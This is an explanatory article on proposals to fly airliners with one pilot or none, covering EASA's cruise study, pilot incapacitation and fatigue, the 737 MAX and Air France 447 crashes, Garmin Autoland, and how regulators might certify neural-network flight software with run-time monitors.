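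Pilots' unions oppose both the cruise proposal and single-pilot flights. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, told ICAO's assembly that automation should support two pilots and cannot make up for the loss of one. Germany's Vereinigung Cockpit says it is open to new technology that improves safety, but rejects a lone pilot in any phase of flight, according to Fliegerweb's *VC lehnt Single Pilot Operations ab*. The unions' strongest argument concerns particular tasks that somebody or something would have to take over, so it does not depend on their interest in protecting jobs or on manufacturers' interest in selling aircraft.

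### What the second pilot does

| Second pilot's task | Possible replacement | What it would leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Catching the other pilot's mistakes | Software that checks predictable entries | Decisions that designers did not predict |
| Sharing the work in an emergency | Software that prompts each step | One person still has to fly, diagnose the fault and talk to controllers |
| Noticing that the other pilot is ill, and taking over | Cameras, a button to press regularly, visits from cabin crew | Subtle illness, and cargo flights with no cabin crew |
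| Deterring or resisting a deliberate act | Security systems that nobody has yet specified | An attack by the only person at the controls |

Cross-checking matters even when both pilots are healthy and competent. In a simulator experiment that Rutten and colleagues describe, a lone pilot dealing with a passenger's medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The error emerged only after the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. Software could have warned that a runway was too short, but it would have been less likely to flag poor judgement in weighing the weather, the fuel and the patient's condition.

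A second pilot is valuable when there is a fire on board. The crew may have to put on oxygen masks and smoke goggles, then switch off one system after another to find the source of the smoke. Meanwhile, somebody has to fly the aircraft, choose an airport and check its weather. Two pilots can divide this work, but a lone pilot has to keep stopping one task to do another and may forget where they left off.

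### When a pilot is the danger

In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that he did so deliberately. The captain had left the cockpit for only a few minutes, whereas the cruise proposal would leave one pilot alone for up to two and a half hours. After the crash, many airlines required a flight attendant to step into the cockpit whenever a pilot left. An attendant who had to stay for a whole rest period could do little other work.

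The flydubai incident of 30 September 2026 began with both pilots in the cockpit. Gulf News' *flydubai incident* (2026) reports the United Arab Emirates attorney-general's allegation that the 29-year-old co-pilot attacked the captain with an emergency axe on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv, intending to crash into the airport terminal. The captain fought back. A pilot travelling on board to work on the return flight saw the cockpit door repeatedly opening and closing, let himself in with the access code, and helped to restrain the co-pilot. The crew for the return flight then landed the aircraft in Saudi Arabia. news.at's *Emirate* reports that the aircraft, with 174 people on board, had dropped nearly 4,300 metres in 30 seconds. Unlike Gulf News, it reports that the weapon was a knife and that the captain unlocked the door. The investigation continues and no court has tested the allegations.

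Supporters of single-pilot flights could point out that the alleged attacker was himself the second pilot. An airline that employs fewer pilots has fewer people who might try to harm their passengers. But if the lone pilot is the attacker, nobody in the cockpit can resist, and a locked door keeps everyone else out. The flydubai captain held out until help arrived. That flight also had two spare pilots on board, which is unusual, so the incident is not good evidence that an ordinary crew would have survived the same attack.

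Better vetting would help whether the cockpit has one pilot or two. The co-pilot had joined flydubai only in January, and The New Indian Express's *What we know about FlyDubai co-pilot after cockpit attack* (2026) says the case raises questions about how thoroughly the airline checks applicants. But vetting cannot catch someone whose state of mind changes after they are hired.

### The study for EASA

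EASA commissioned Rutten and colleagues at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to find out whether one pilot during cruise could be as safe as two. They divided flying into scenarios, such as a fuel leak or an ill passenger, and compared how a normal crew and a lone pilot would handle each. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in realistic simulators of the Airbus A320 and A350.

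Incapacitation was one of the main hazards. In an older simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, averaging 90 seconds. A colleague can spot sweating, a change in skin colour or an illogical action, and then ask a question. The researchers found no instrument that detects every form of incapacitation. Cameras that track the eyelids may not work well with sunglasses or in poor light, and software that looks for odd inputs has few to check when the pilot may not need to touch anything for a long time. If cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes, they would find an unconscious pilot after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as a colleague would take.

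The resting pilot may be slow to help after waking. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after sleep, can last up to 35 minutes. In the simulator, crews who had just ended a rest period early handled an engine fire as well as other crews did. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because few pilots took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

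If a woken pilot has to wait 35 minutes for sleep inertia to pass before helping, the other pilot must handle most of an emergency alone, but without a waiting period, someone who is half asleep may make a critical decision. Most pilots in one experiment found a fixed waiting period hard to follow, and several called it unrealistic. Captains in particular are unlikely to wait while a co-pilot deals with a failing aircraft.

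A sudden loss of cabin pressure allows no time for either approach. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. The researchers were unsure whether a sleeping pilot could wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

Even toilet breaks are a serious obstacle. The pilot flying alone would have to stay strapped in for the concept's 150 minutes, but healthy pilots go only a little over two hours between breaks on average. A pilot who could not wait would have to wake the other one and either hand over the controls to someone still groggy or stay at the controls in a state the researchers would count as incapacitated.

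Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not measure an accident rate for lone pilots, so they have not shown that the proposal would make flying more dangerous by any particular amount. They also could not assess the manufacturers' planned systems, because the manufacturers had not provided details. But the manufacturers are asking for the change, so it is their job to supply the evidence, and without it, keeping the two-pilot rule is the right decision.

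### Tired pilots

Fatigue supports arguments on both sides. In October, Daleo (2026) reported in *Survey* on a study by the consultancy Baines Simmons for the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions. More than three-quarters of about 7,200 European pilots said they had fallen asleep on duty at least once in the previous four weeks. These were microsleeps, which usually last a few seconds.

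The survey does not show that three-quarters of all European pilots have microsleeps every month, because exhausted pilots may have been more likely to reply and pilots cannot always tell whether they briefly fell asleep. If 36,000 pilots received the survey and none of those who ignored it had microsleeps, the true share would be 15%. Even that would be a serious problem, but a safety case would need the rate of microsleeps per flight, which this figure does not give.

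Manufacturers can argue that tired pilots should have more chances to sleep in a proper bunk, but while one pilot sleeps, the other is alone during the most monotonous part of the flight. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots thought they had had microsleeps. A colleague in the next seat can start a conversation or notice a drooping head, although this protection is imperfect because two pilots on the same roster tend to get tired at the same time. To test the proposal fairly, an airline could compare how alert pilots are at landing on flights with and without bunk rest, and also measure how alert each pilot is while alone.

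### What the 1% rule requires of a replacement

Aviation doctors use the 1% rule to decide how much risk of sudden illness is acceptable in an airline pilot. A pilot may fly with a colleague if the chance of medical incapacitation is no more than 1% a year. Since a year has 8,760 hours, this is roughly one incapacitation per million hours.

*Return to flying after coronary artery disease* explains that the rule is based on a target of no more than one fatal accident from all causes per 10 million flying hours. Pilot incapacitation may cause only a hundredth of these accidents, or one per billion hours. Something must therefore prevent 999 out of every 1,000 incapacitations from ending in a fatal accident.

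This protection depends on both the second pilot and the timing of the illness. Suppose that a tenth of flying time is critical, such as take-off and landing, when the aircraft is close to the ground. Suppose also that when one pilot collapses, the other always copes in the cruise but fails once in 100 times in a critical phase. Over a billion hours, there would be 1,000 incapacitations, 100 of them in critical phases, and one accident.

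The table shows what happens when an automatic system replaces the second pilot for the whole flight. It includes only cases where the pilot at the controls becomes incapacitated.

| Who or what takes over | Incapacitations per billion hours | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Second pilot | 1,000 | 1 |
| Nobody | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A system that fails once in 100 times | 1,000 | 10 |
| A system that fails once in 1,000 times | 1,000 | 1 |

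A system that failed once in 100 times throughout the flight would match the second pilot's performance in the critical phases but miss the overall target by a factor of ten. The system needs to succeed 999 times in 1,000 overall, because a failure in the cruise would leave nobody to fly the aircraft. That figure has to cover every step, from noticing the incapacitation to taking control, choosing an airport and landing. If these four steps shared the permitted failures equally, each could fail only once in 4,000 times.

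The requirement could be somewhat looser, because pilots fall ill less often than the rule allows. *Endogenous Risk Factors of Cardiovascular Diseases (CVDs) in Military Professionals* gives a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. (The companion study for EASA gives 0.45 per 10 million hours, which looks like a mistake.) At 0.45 per million, the system could fail in one of every 450 incapacitations and still meet the target.

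Engineers could test this requirement far more easily than a failure rate of one in a billion hours. By the zero-event formula, 3,000 staged incapacitations without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 incapacitations. The tests would have to resemble real illnesses, though, because a volunteer who slumps forward on cue is much easier to detect than a pilot who is slowly becoming confused.

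The rate of false alarms needs a limit too. If a system wrongly decided that the pilot was incapacitated once every 10,000 hours, it would take control from about 100 healthy pilots for every sick one. That rate might be tolerable in the cruise proposal, where a false alarm would mainly wake the resting pilot. Taking over from a healthy pilot just before landing would be much more dangerous.

The 1% rule also covers only the rarer part of the problem. In the survey for EASA, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, or 2,000 times as often as the rule allows for medical incapacitation. The survey did not define "subtle incapacitation", and many of these cases were probably fatigue. Most would cause no harm even if the pilot were flying alone. But no more than one case in two million could end in a crash if fatal accidents are to stay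 within one per billion flight hours.

Accident records show that a second pilot is valuable, but not exactly how reliable that backup is. American data from the 1980s, which Rutten and colleagues cite, include 51 pilot incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter and similar flights had 32 incapacitations and 32 deaths, with all the deaths on single-pilot flights. The 51 safe landings are only enough to conclude that the second pilot probably fails less than about once in 17 times. The stricter figure of once in 100 has to rest on other evidence, such as simulator tests.

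### A pilot on the ground

A pilot on the ground could supply some of the judgement that software lacks. Realtid points out that airline control centres already monitor weather, fuel decisions and technical faults for flights in progress. A ground pilot could check a lone pilot's choice of diversion airport, and a half-second communication delay would hardly matter.

The radio link would matter much more if the ground pilot had to land the aircraft. It would have to work whenever the pilot on board fell ill, and it would have to be secure against takeover. Vereinigung Cockpit argued in 2022 that existing links were neither secure nor fast enough for commercial flights. Rutten and colleagues also point to recent jamming and faking of satellite navigation signals. An attacker could misuse any link that lets someone on the ground fly the aircraft, including one meant to protect passengers from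 a rogue pilot.

A ground pilot watching several flights would also have the weaknesses of the remote staff who help driverless taxis. After a long quiet period, the ground pilot would suddenly have to understand an unfamiliar emergency within seconds. Many aircraft could need help at once, for example when a storm closes a busy airport. Unlike the taxis that stopped in San Francisco's blackout, an aircraft running short of fuel cannot wait for an answer. A ground pilot is therefore more useful as an adviser than as the only replacement for a pilot who has collapsed.

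### The older Citations

Pilots in the United States have already flown small jets alone. Cessna certified its older Citation 500-series jets for two pilots, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed specially trained pilots to fly them alone. The FAA withdrew these exemptions in late September 2026. Godlewski (2026) reports in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* that an FAA review found "widespread non-compliance" with the terms of the exemptions.

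The FAA also reviewed 18 years of accidents, according to AVweb, and found that older Citations flown by one pilot had about twice the accident rate of comparable Citations approved for one pilot from the start. This suggests that an aircraft designed and approved for a lone pilot may be safer than one that needs an exemption, although differences in age, training and use could also explain the gap. The review did not compare flying with one pilot to flying with two.

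The National Business Aviation Association and the Citation Jet Pilots Association questioned the data because the FAA had counted accidents per aircraft instead of per flight hour. Counting per hour could change the result. Suppose 100 older jets had ten accidents and 100 newer ones had five. If each older jet flew twice as many hours as each newer one, the two groups would have the same accident rate per hour. If it flew half as many, the older jets' rate would be four times as high. The FAA should publish the hours, or a good estimate of them, before anyone relies on the figure of two.

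Besides that figure, the FAA's case for withdrawing the exemptions rested on training. The agency had accepted special training as a substitute for the second pilot, so if the training was not done properly, the safety argument failed whatever the accident rate. The FAA may still offer another route to single-pilot flying. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*, reports that the industry has proposed extra training and a supplemental type certificate, which is an approval for modifying an existing aircraft design. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said the idea deserved a closer look, but insisted on an equivalent level of safety. The agency has given no timetable.

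The decision provides little evidence about how safe an airliner would be with one pilot. Many Citation pilots fly privately, without an airline's training department, dispatchers or strict procedures, and their aircraft have older equipment. An airliner also carries ten or a hundred times as many people, so its passengers need a higher standard of protection. The lesson about enforcement does apply to airlines. If regulators ever let them replace a pilot with rest periods, training and new procedures, regulators will have to check that crews follow these requirements on ordinary flights, including the awkward rule about waiting after sleep.

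### What EASA has done since

In January 2025, before it published the study, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). After the study, EASA said it would concentrate on "smart cockpit" technology for flights with two pilots, including equipment to reduce workload and to monitor whether pilots are alert and well. The agency will consider smaller crews only if this technology first improves safety in normal service.

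None of the 15 new actions in EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) 2026* (2026) is about reducing crews, though one concerns the systems that alert pilots to faults on large aircraft. Dubois writes in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Dragonfly, an Airbus automation project, may remain at the research stage for years without regulators' support. But ALPA, the American pilots' union, warns in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended.

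EASA's order of work is sensible even if no airline ever removes a pilot, because a monitor that detects drowsiness would be useful in any cockpit. Using monitors on real flights would also produce evidence that simulators cannot. Suppose airlines fitted them to 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year with two pilots. The pilots would spend a total of 8 million hours a year at the controls, which at the survey's rate would mean about 16,000 cases of subtle incapacitation. Engineers could compare the monitors' alerts with what the pilots noticed in each other, although they would miss any case that both the monitor and the other pilot overlooked. They would still have to test the detection of medical incapacitation mainly in simulators, because there would be only about eight cases a year even at the limit the 1% rule allows.

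## Certifying flight automation that has no pilot behind it

Regulators approve an airliner on the assumption that a trained crew is on board. Many of the calculations behind that approval are based on the crew noticing and correcting failures, so engineers have to redo those calculations for an aircraft with no pilot.

### From a list of functions to a permitted failure rate

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list everything the aircraft has to do, such as showing its speed or braking on the runway, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They then classify each failure by its effect. The class determines how often the failure is allowed to happen and how strictly the manufacturer must develop any software involved.

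The classes and rates below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains one way for makers of large aircraft to meet the agency's safety rule. The software levels come from DO-178C, the standard that manufacturers and regulators use for aircraft software.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
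| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too busy to work reliably, or a few people badly hurt | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

Engineers then choose a design and check that it meets these rates, using methods such as those in ARP4761A, SAE's guide to safety assessment. The design must also ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so engineers duplicate critical equipment even when each part is very reliable.

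Software needs different treatment because it fails through design mistakes, not wear. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so DO-178C controls how people write and check the software. A level D program must meet 26 objectives and a level A program 71. At level A, engineers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and their tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. A level A rating does not mean that anyone has measured a rate of one failure in a billion hours, because no practical test could do so.

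*AMJ 25.1309*, an older European guidance text, derives the one-in-a-billion figure from a historical record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Regulators attributed about a tenth of these accidents to the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last step assumes that 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident and gives each a hundredth of that total, or one per billion flight hours.

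That assumption matters for pilotless aircraft. If removing the pilot raised the number of potentially fatal failures from 100 to 300, an aircraft could meet the limit for each failure and still have three times as many fatal accidents as regulators intended. Regulators would have to tighten the limit for each failure or set an overall limit for the aircraft.

### Two channels and a shared cause

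A fault tree shows how smaller failures combine into a dangerous one. Suppose an aircraft has two flight control computers, called channels, and crashes only if both fail. Each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, engineers can multiply the two rates to find that both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. That is a tenth of the maximum rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

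If 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a loss of shared electrical power, that cause occurs once in 10 million hours. Engineers add this rate to the rate at which both channels fail independently, because either event leads to the crash.

| Design | Double failures by coincidence, per billion hours | Shared-cause failures, per billion hours | Total |
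|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully independent channels | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Two channels, 1% shared | 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Three channels, 1% shared by all | Almost 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two channels, each ten times as reliable, 1% shared | 0.001 | 10 | 10 |
| Two channels, 0.009% shared | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The shared cause makes a double failure 1,000 times more likely and accounts for 99.9% of its total probability. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would have a double failure about every two and a half years instead of every 2,500 years. A third channel does not help, because the same power failure disables it too. Engineers have to remove the shared cause, for example by giving each channel its own power supply, sensors and wiring.

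If a manufacturer cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats them as a single failure. Its examples of common causes include fires, leaking fluids, a sensor that supplies several systems, and mistakes in the original requirements. A second channel therefore adds no safety if it runs the same faulty program as the first.

A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. Under the FAA's guidance, a manufacturer can test the backup often enough to keep the chance of a hidden failure below one in 1,000. A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would need a test at least every 100 hours. The main system could then fail as often as once in a million hours, because a catastrophe would require both to fail. Talking and flying provide this kind of test for a second pilot on every flight, but engineers have to build it into a standby computer.

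### Where the calculation counts on a pilot

Engineers can put a failure in a less serious class if the crew can correct it. To claim this "pilot credit", they must show that the aircraft will alert the crew, and that the crew will recognise the problem and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists judge this together and may confirm it in a simulator.

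The FAA lets a safety analysis assume that the crew will successfully correct a system failure if they can recognise it and correct it without too much work. It does not ask for a probability that the crew will fail, because it does not think anyone can calculate one. The analysis therefore treats a pilot who would cope 99 times in 100 the same as one who would never fail. The FAA warns manufacturers not to use crew action in place of sound design, but the method still makes it easy to give pilots too much credit.

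Suppose the motor that adjusts an aircraft's tail runs by itself once in 100,000 hours and pushes the nose down. If a pilot can easily switch it off, engineers might class the failure as major, and the motor would meet the limit for that class. With no pilot, the same failure is catastrophic, so the motor fails 10,000 times more often than allowed and also breaks the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

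The manufacturer could add an automatic cut-out with its own sensor and power supply. It would have to work in all but one of every 10,000 runaways. By the zero-event formula, 30,000 staged runaways without a failure would show this with 95% confidence, and that many could be staged in a simulator. Engineers would also have to ask what happens if the cut-out disables a motor that is working properly.

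They would need to repeat this for every failure that relies on a pilot. They would also have to add the pilot's tasks, including looking out of the window and judging the weather, to the list of functions. The severity classes would need new definitions too, since "major" and "hazardous" partly depend on how busy the crew is.

### The response Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX crashes show how badly it can go wrong to assume that pilots will correct a failure, even with two of them on board. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pointing too steeply into the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors measuring that angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the reading stayed high, MCAS could push the nose down again a few seconds after the pilot had countered the first push.

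On 29 October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 final report that the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. That crew did switch off the electric motor that moved the tail, but they could not turn the backup wheel by hand at high speed. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

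The NTSB, America's accident investigator, took part in both inquiries and examined Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS command. The NTSB found that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and that FAA guidance had allowed the assumption without giving clear instructions about multiple alerts. The false reading had also set off warnings about a stall and unreliable speed. According to the NTSB report quoted by KALW (2019), neither Boeing's safety assessment nor its simulator tests examined how these alerts together would affect the pilots.

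The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit to help. Of the three flights known to have had this fault, two crashed. Three flights are too few to measure how often pilots would cope, but the estimated crash rate depends heavily on that figure. If a sensor failed this way once in 100,000 hours and crews coped 99 times in 100, there would be one crash in 10 million hours. If they coped only one time in three, there would be one in 150,000 hours.

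Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document failures and pilot response times more clearly, and the agency included this in its 2024 guidance. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, stay off if they disagree, and push the nose down only once each time the angle rises. The remedy works because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A pilotless aircraft that depended on the angle reading could not simply switch the function off. It would need at least a third source of information to identify the faulty sensor.

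The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a reason to give automation less power, at least when it acts on a single unchecked reading. Supporters of pilotless flight can fairly add that Boeing's analysis relied on pilots to step in when the system failed. But removing the pilots would not have made the faulty design safer, and the one flight that survived would have crashed too.

### Air France 447 and the sudden handover

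On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris entered cloud containing ice crystals while the captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The ice blocked all three sets of tubes that measure airspeed, a common-cause failure of the kind in the fault tree. Without reliable airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected.

According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, one co-pilot then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to nearly 38,000, lost speed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The speed readings had been wrong for only about a minute. The crew never understood that they had stalled, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

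The warning became confusing. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the reading. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned.

This crash supports the case for more automation, provided the automation can keep flying when information is missing. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a known nose angle and engine power, which software could have done for a minute without knowing the speed. The BEA also criticised the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, so the crash supports better pilot training too. It does not support automation that hands control to a surprised person when conditions become difficult.

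The lessons of the two accidents do not conflict. The software on the MAX should have stopped acting when the two sensors disagreed, because the aircraft could fly without it, whereas stopping was itself dangerous on the Airbus. Engineers designing a pilotless aircraft have to decide whether each function is safe to switch off, and provide another way of performing it if it is not.

### Aircraft that land or fly without a pilot

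Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system for small aircraft. It chooses an airport, warns controllers by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems unable to fly.

According to Garmin, Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet from Aspen, Colorado. The operator told The Air Current that Autoland engaged automatically because the cabin air had become too thin. The aircraft landed safely near Denver. Flying's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reports that both pilots were conscious and chose to monitor the system instead of switching it off. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the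 next day at only 11,000 feet.

The landing shows that the system can work outside a test, but the pilots could have taken over if the system had failed. One success is also very little evidence of reliability. Even a system that failed 19 times in 20 would have a 5% chance of passing a single trial.

An emergency system can be useful without being reliable enough to replace a healthy pilot. If Autoland failed once in 100 landings, it would still save 99 of every 100 flights that would otherwise crash. If it landed every flight, one in 100 would end in an accident. Controllers also clear other traffic out of the way for an emergency landing, which they could not do for every arrival at a busy airport.

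China has gone further with a much smaller aircraft. In October 2023, its aviation regulator certified EHang's EH216-S, which carries two passengers and no pilot on preset routes while staff monitor it from the ground. In March 2025, the regulator gave two companies permission to carry paying passengers. The aircraft has 16 propellers, so losing one need not be fatal, and its short, low flights avoid many of the situations an airline pilot handles. The approval is evidence that a regulator will accept pilotless flight within tight limits, but little evidence that one would accept it for an airliner crossing an ocean.

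American companies have planned for someone on the ground to supervise the aircraft. Reliable Robotics is automating a Cessna cargo aircraft, and the FAA accepted its certification plan in 2023. The FAA thereby agreed on how the company would have to show that the aircraft is safe, but did not judge whether it had done so. Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary, is developing a four-seat air taxi with no pilot on board.

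A remote supervisor can count as a pilot for certification only if the radio link works when the aircraft needs urgent help. Suppose the link fails once in 1,000 hours for six minutes, so it is down one ten-thousandth of the time. If the aircraft also needs urgent help once in 1,000 hours, the two will coincide once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the acceptable rate if the result would be a crash. They would coincide more often if the same storm caused both. The aircraft must therefore handle almost all urgent failures alone and leave the supervisor those that can wait.

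### Why learned software does not fit DO-178C

The systems described so far can use ordinary software, in which people write each rule, but replacing a pilot's eyes will probably require neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains why neural networks fit the existing standard badly. All three work for aviation manufacturers, which want to sell such systems.

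DO-178C requires engineers to trace each requirement to particular parts of the software, but they cannot do this for a requirement such as "find the runway in light rain" when a neural network carries it out. Developers of driverless taxis have the same problem with a requirement to recognise wheelchairs.

The standard's measure of thorough testing is also not useful for a neural network. In ordinary software, an untested line may contain a mistake, so engineers check that their tests run every line. But every input passes through the whole network, so testing a single picture can give a perfect coverage score without showing how the network will handle the next one.

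Engineers train a network on powerful computers, then move it to a small one on the aircraft. The smaller computer may do the arithmetic slightly differently, and the network may produce different outputs as a result. Engineers therefore have to test the installed version as well as the one they trained.

Even so, a trained network whose parameters stay fixed generally produces similar outputs from similar inputs. The FAA calls such a network "learned" AI and distinguishes it from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Initial approvals will cover only learned AI, so at least the system in the air will be the one that engineers tested.

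### What regulators and standards writers propose

EASA, the European regulator, is writing general guidance first. Its central idea is learning assurance, which extends the usual development controls to the data and training behind a neural network. An applicant must show that the data cover the conditions in which the aircraft will fly, keep separate data for testing, and estimate how much worse the network might perform on inputs that were not in its training data. Engineers must also be able to explain the network's results well enough to investigate an error.

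EASA (2026) classifies AI applications by how much the human does. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human involvement. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act, and planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the person is remote or absent. The guidance is still a consultation draft, so it does not give manufacturers a route to approval.

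The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. One of the first involved a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose it because a mistake would matter little; the software is at level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA agreed on how Collins could show compliance. That experience is useful, but it is far from approval for a network that flies the aircraft.

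SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first edition will cover only networks trained in advance on labelled examples, and nothing above level C. The committee was aiming for June 2026, after receiving about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft in late October, with a target date of 31 December.

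The level C limit excludes most of what a pilot does near the ground. A failure while landing an airliner can be catastrophic, so landing software must meet level A, and a manufacturer cannot use the new standard for it. EASA has also said it will not initially accept learned software at levels A or B.

The FAA objects instead that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a network rather than on measuring the finished product. It wants evidence, for example, of the network's expected error and of how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The FAA is right, because a careful process can still produce a poor network. But measurements alone cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, so regulators will need evidence about the process too.

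### Handing control to a simpler system

Engineers may be able to avoid relying on the network for safety by adding a monitor, a simple program that checks the network's commands and hands control to conventional software if they become dangerous. ASTM, another standards body, has published a standard for this arrangement, called run-time assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues list such monitors among the methods under study in Europe. EASA will not lower the level required of a network just because it is part of a larger system, so a manufacturer would still have to persuade the agency that the monitor contains the network's errors.

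Suppose a neural network steers an aircraft towards the runway using a camera. A monitor checks the aircraft's position and rate of descent against radio signals from the airport. If the aircraft strays too far, an ordinary autopilot takes over and climbs away. If the network gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 landings, then to limit accidents to one in a billion landings, the monitor and autopilot must fail to handle such commands no more than once in 100,000 times. Engineers can test a simple monitor that many times in simulation.

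Here too, a single fault can affect both the network and the monitor. If 1% of the dangerous commands came from a fault that also made the monitor miss them, there would be one accident in a million landings, 1,000 times the acceptable rate. The monitor therefore needs its own sensors, or it may approve the network's mistake.

An aircraft that abandons a landing and climbs away must still land later. Air France 447's computers correctly detected that their speed readings disagreed, but they handed control to pilots who could not cope. A pilotless aircraft needs a fallback that can finish the flight without the network, so it must carry enough fuel to reach an airport where conventional equipment can land it. The airline could then use the network to land in more places or in worse weather, while passengers' safety would depend on software that engineers already know how to certify.
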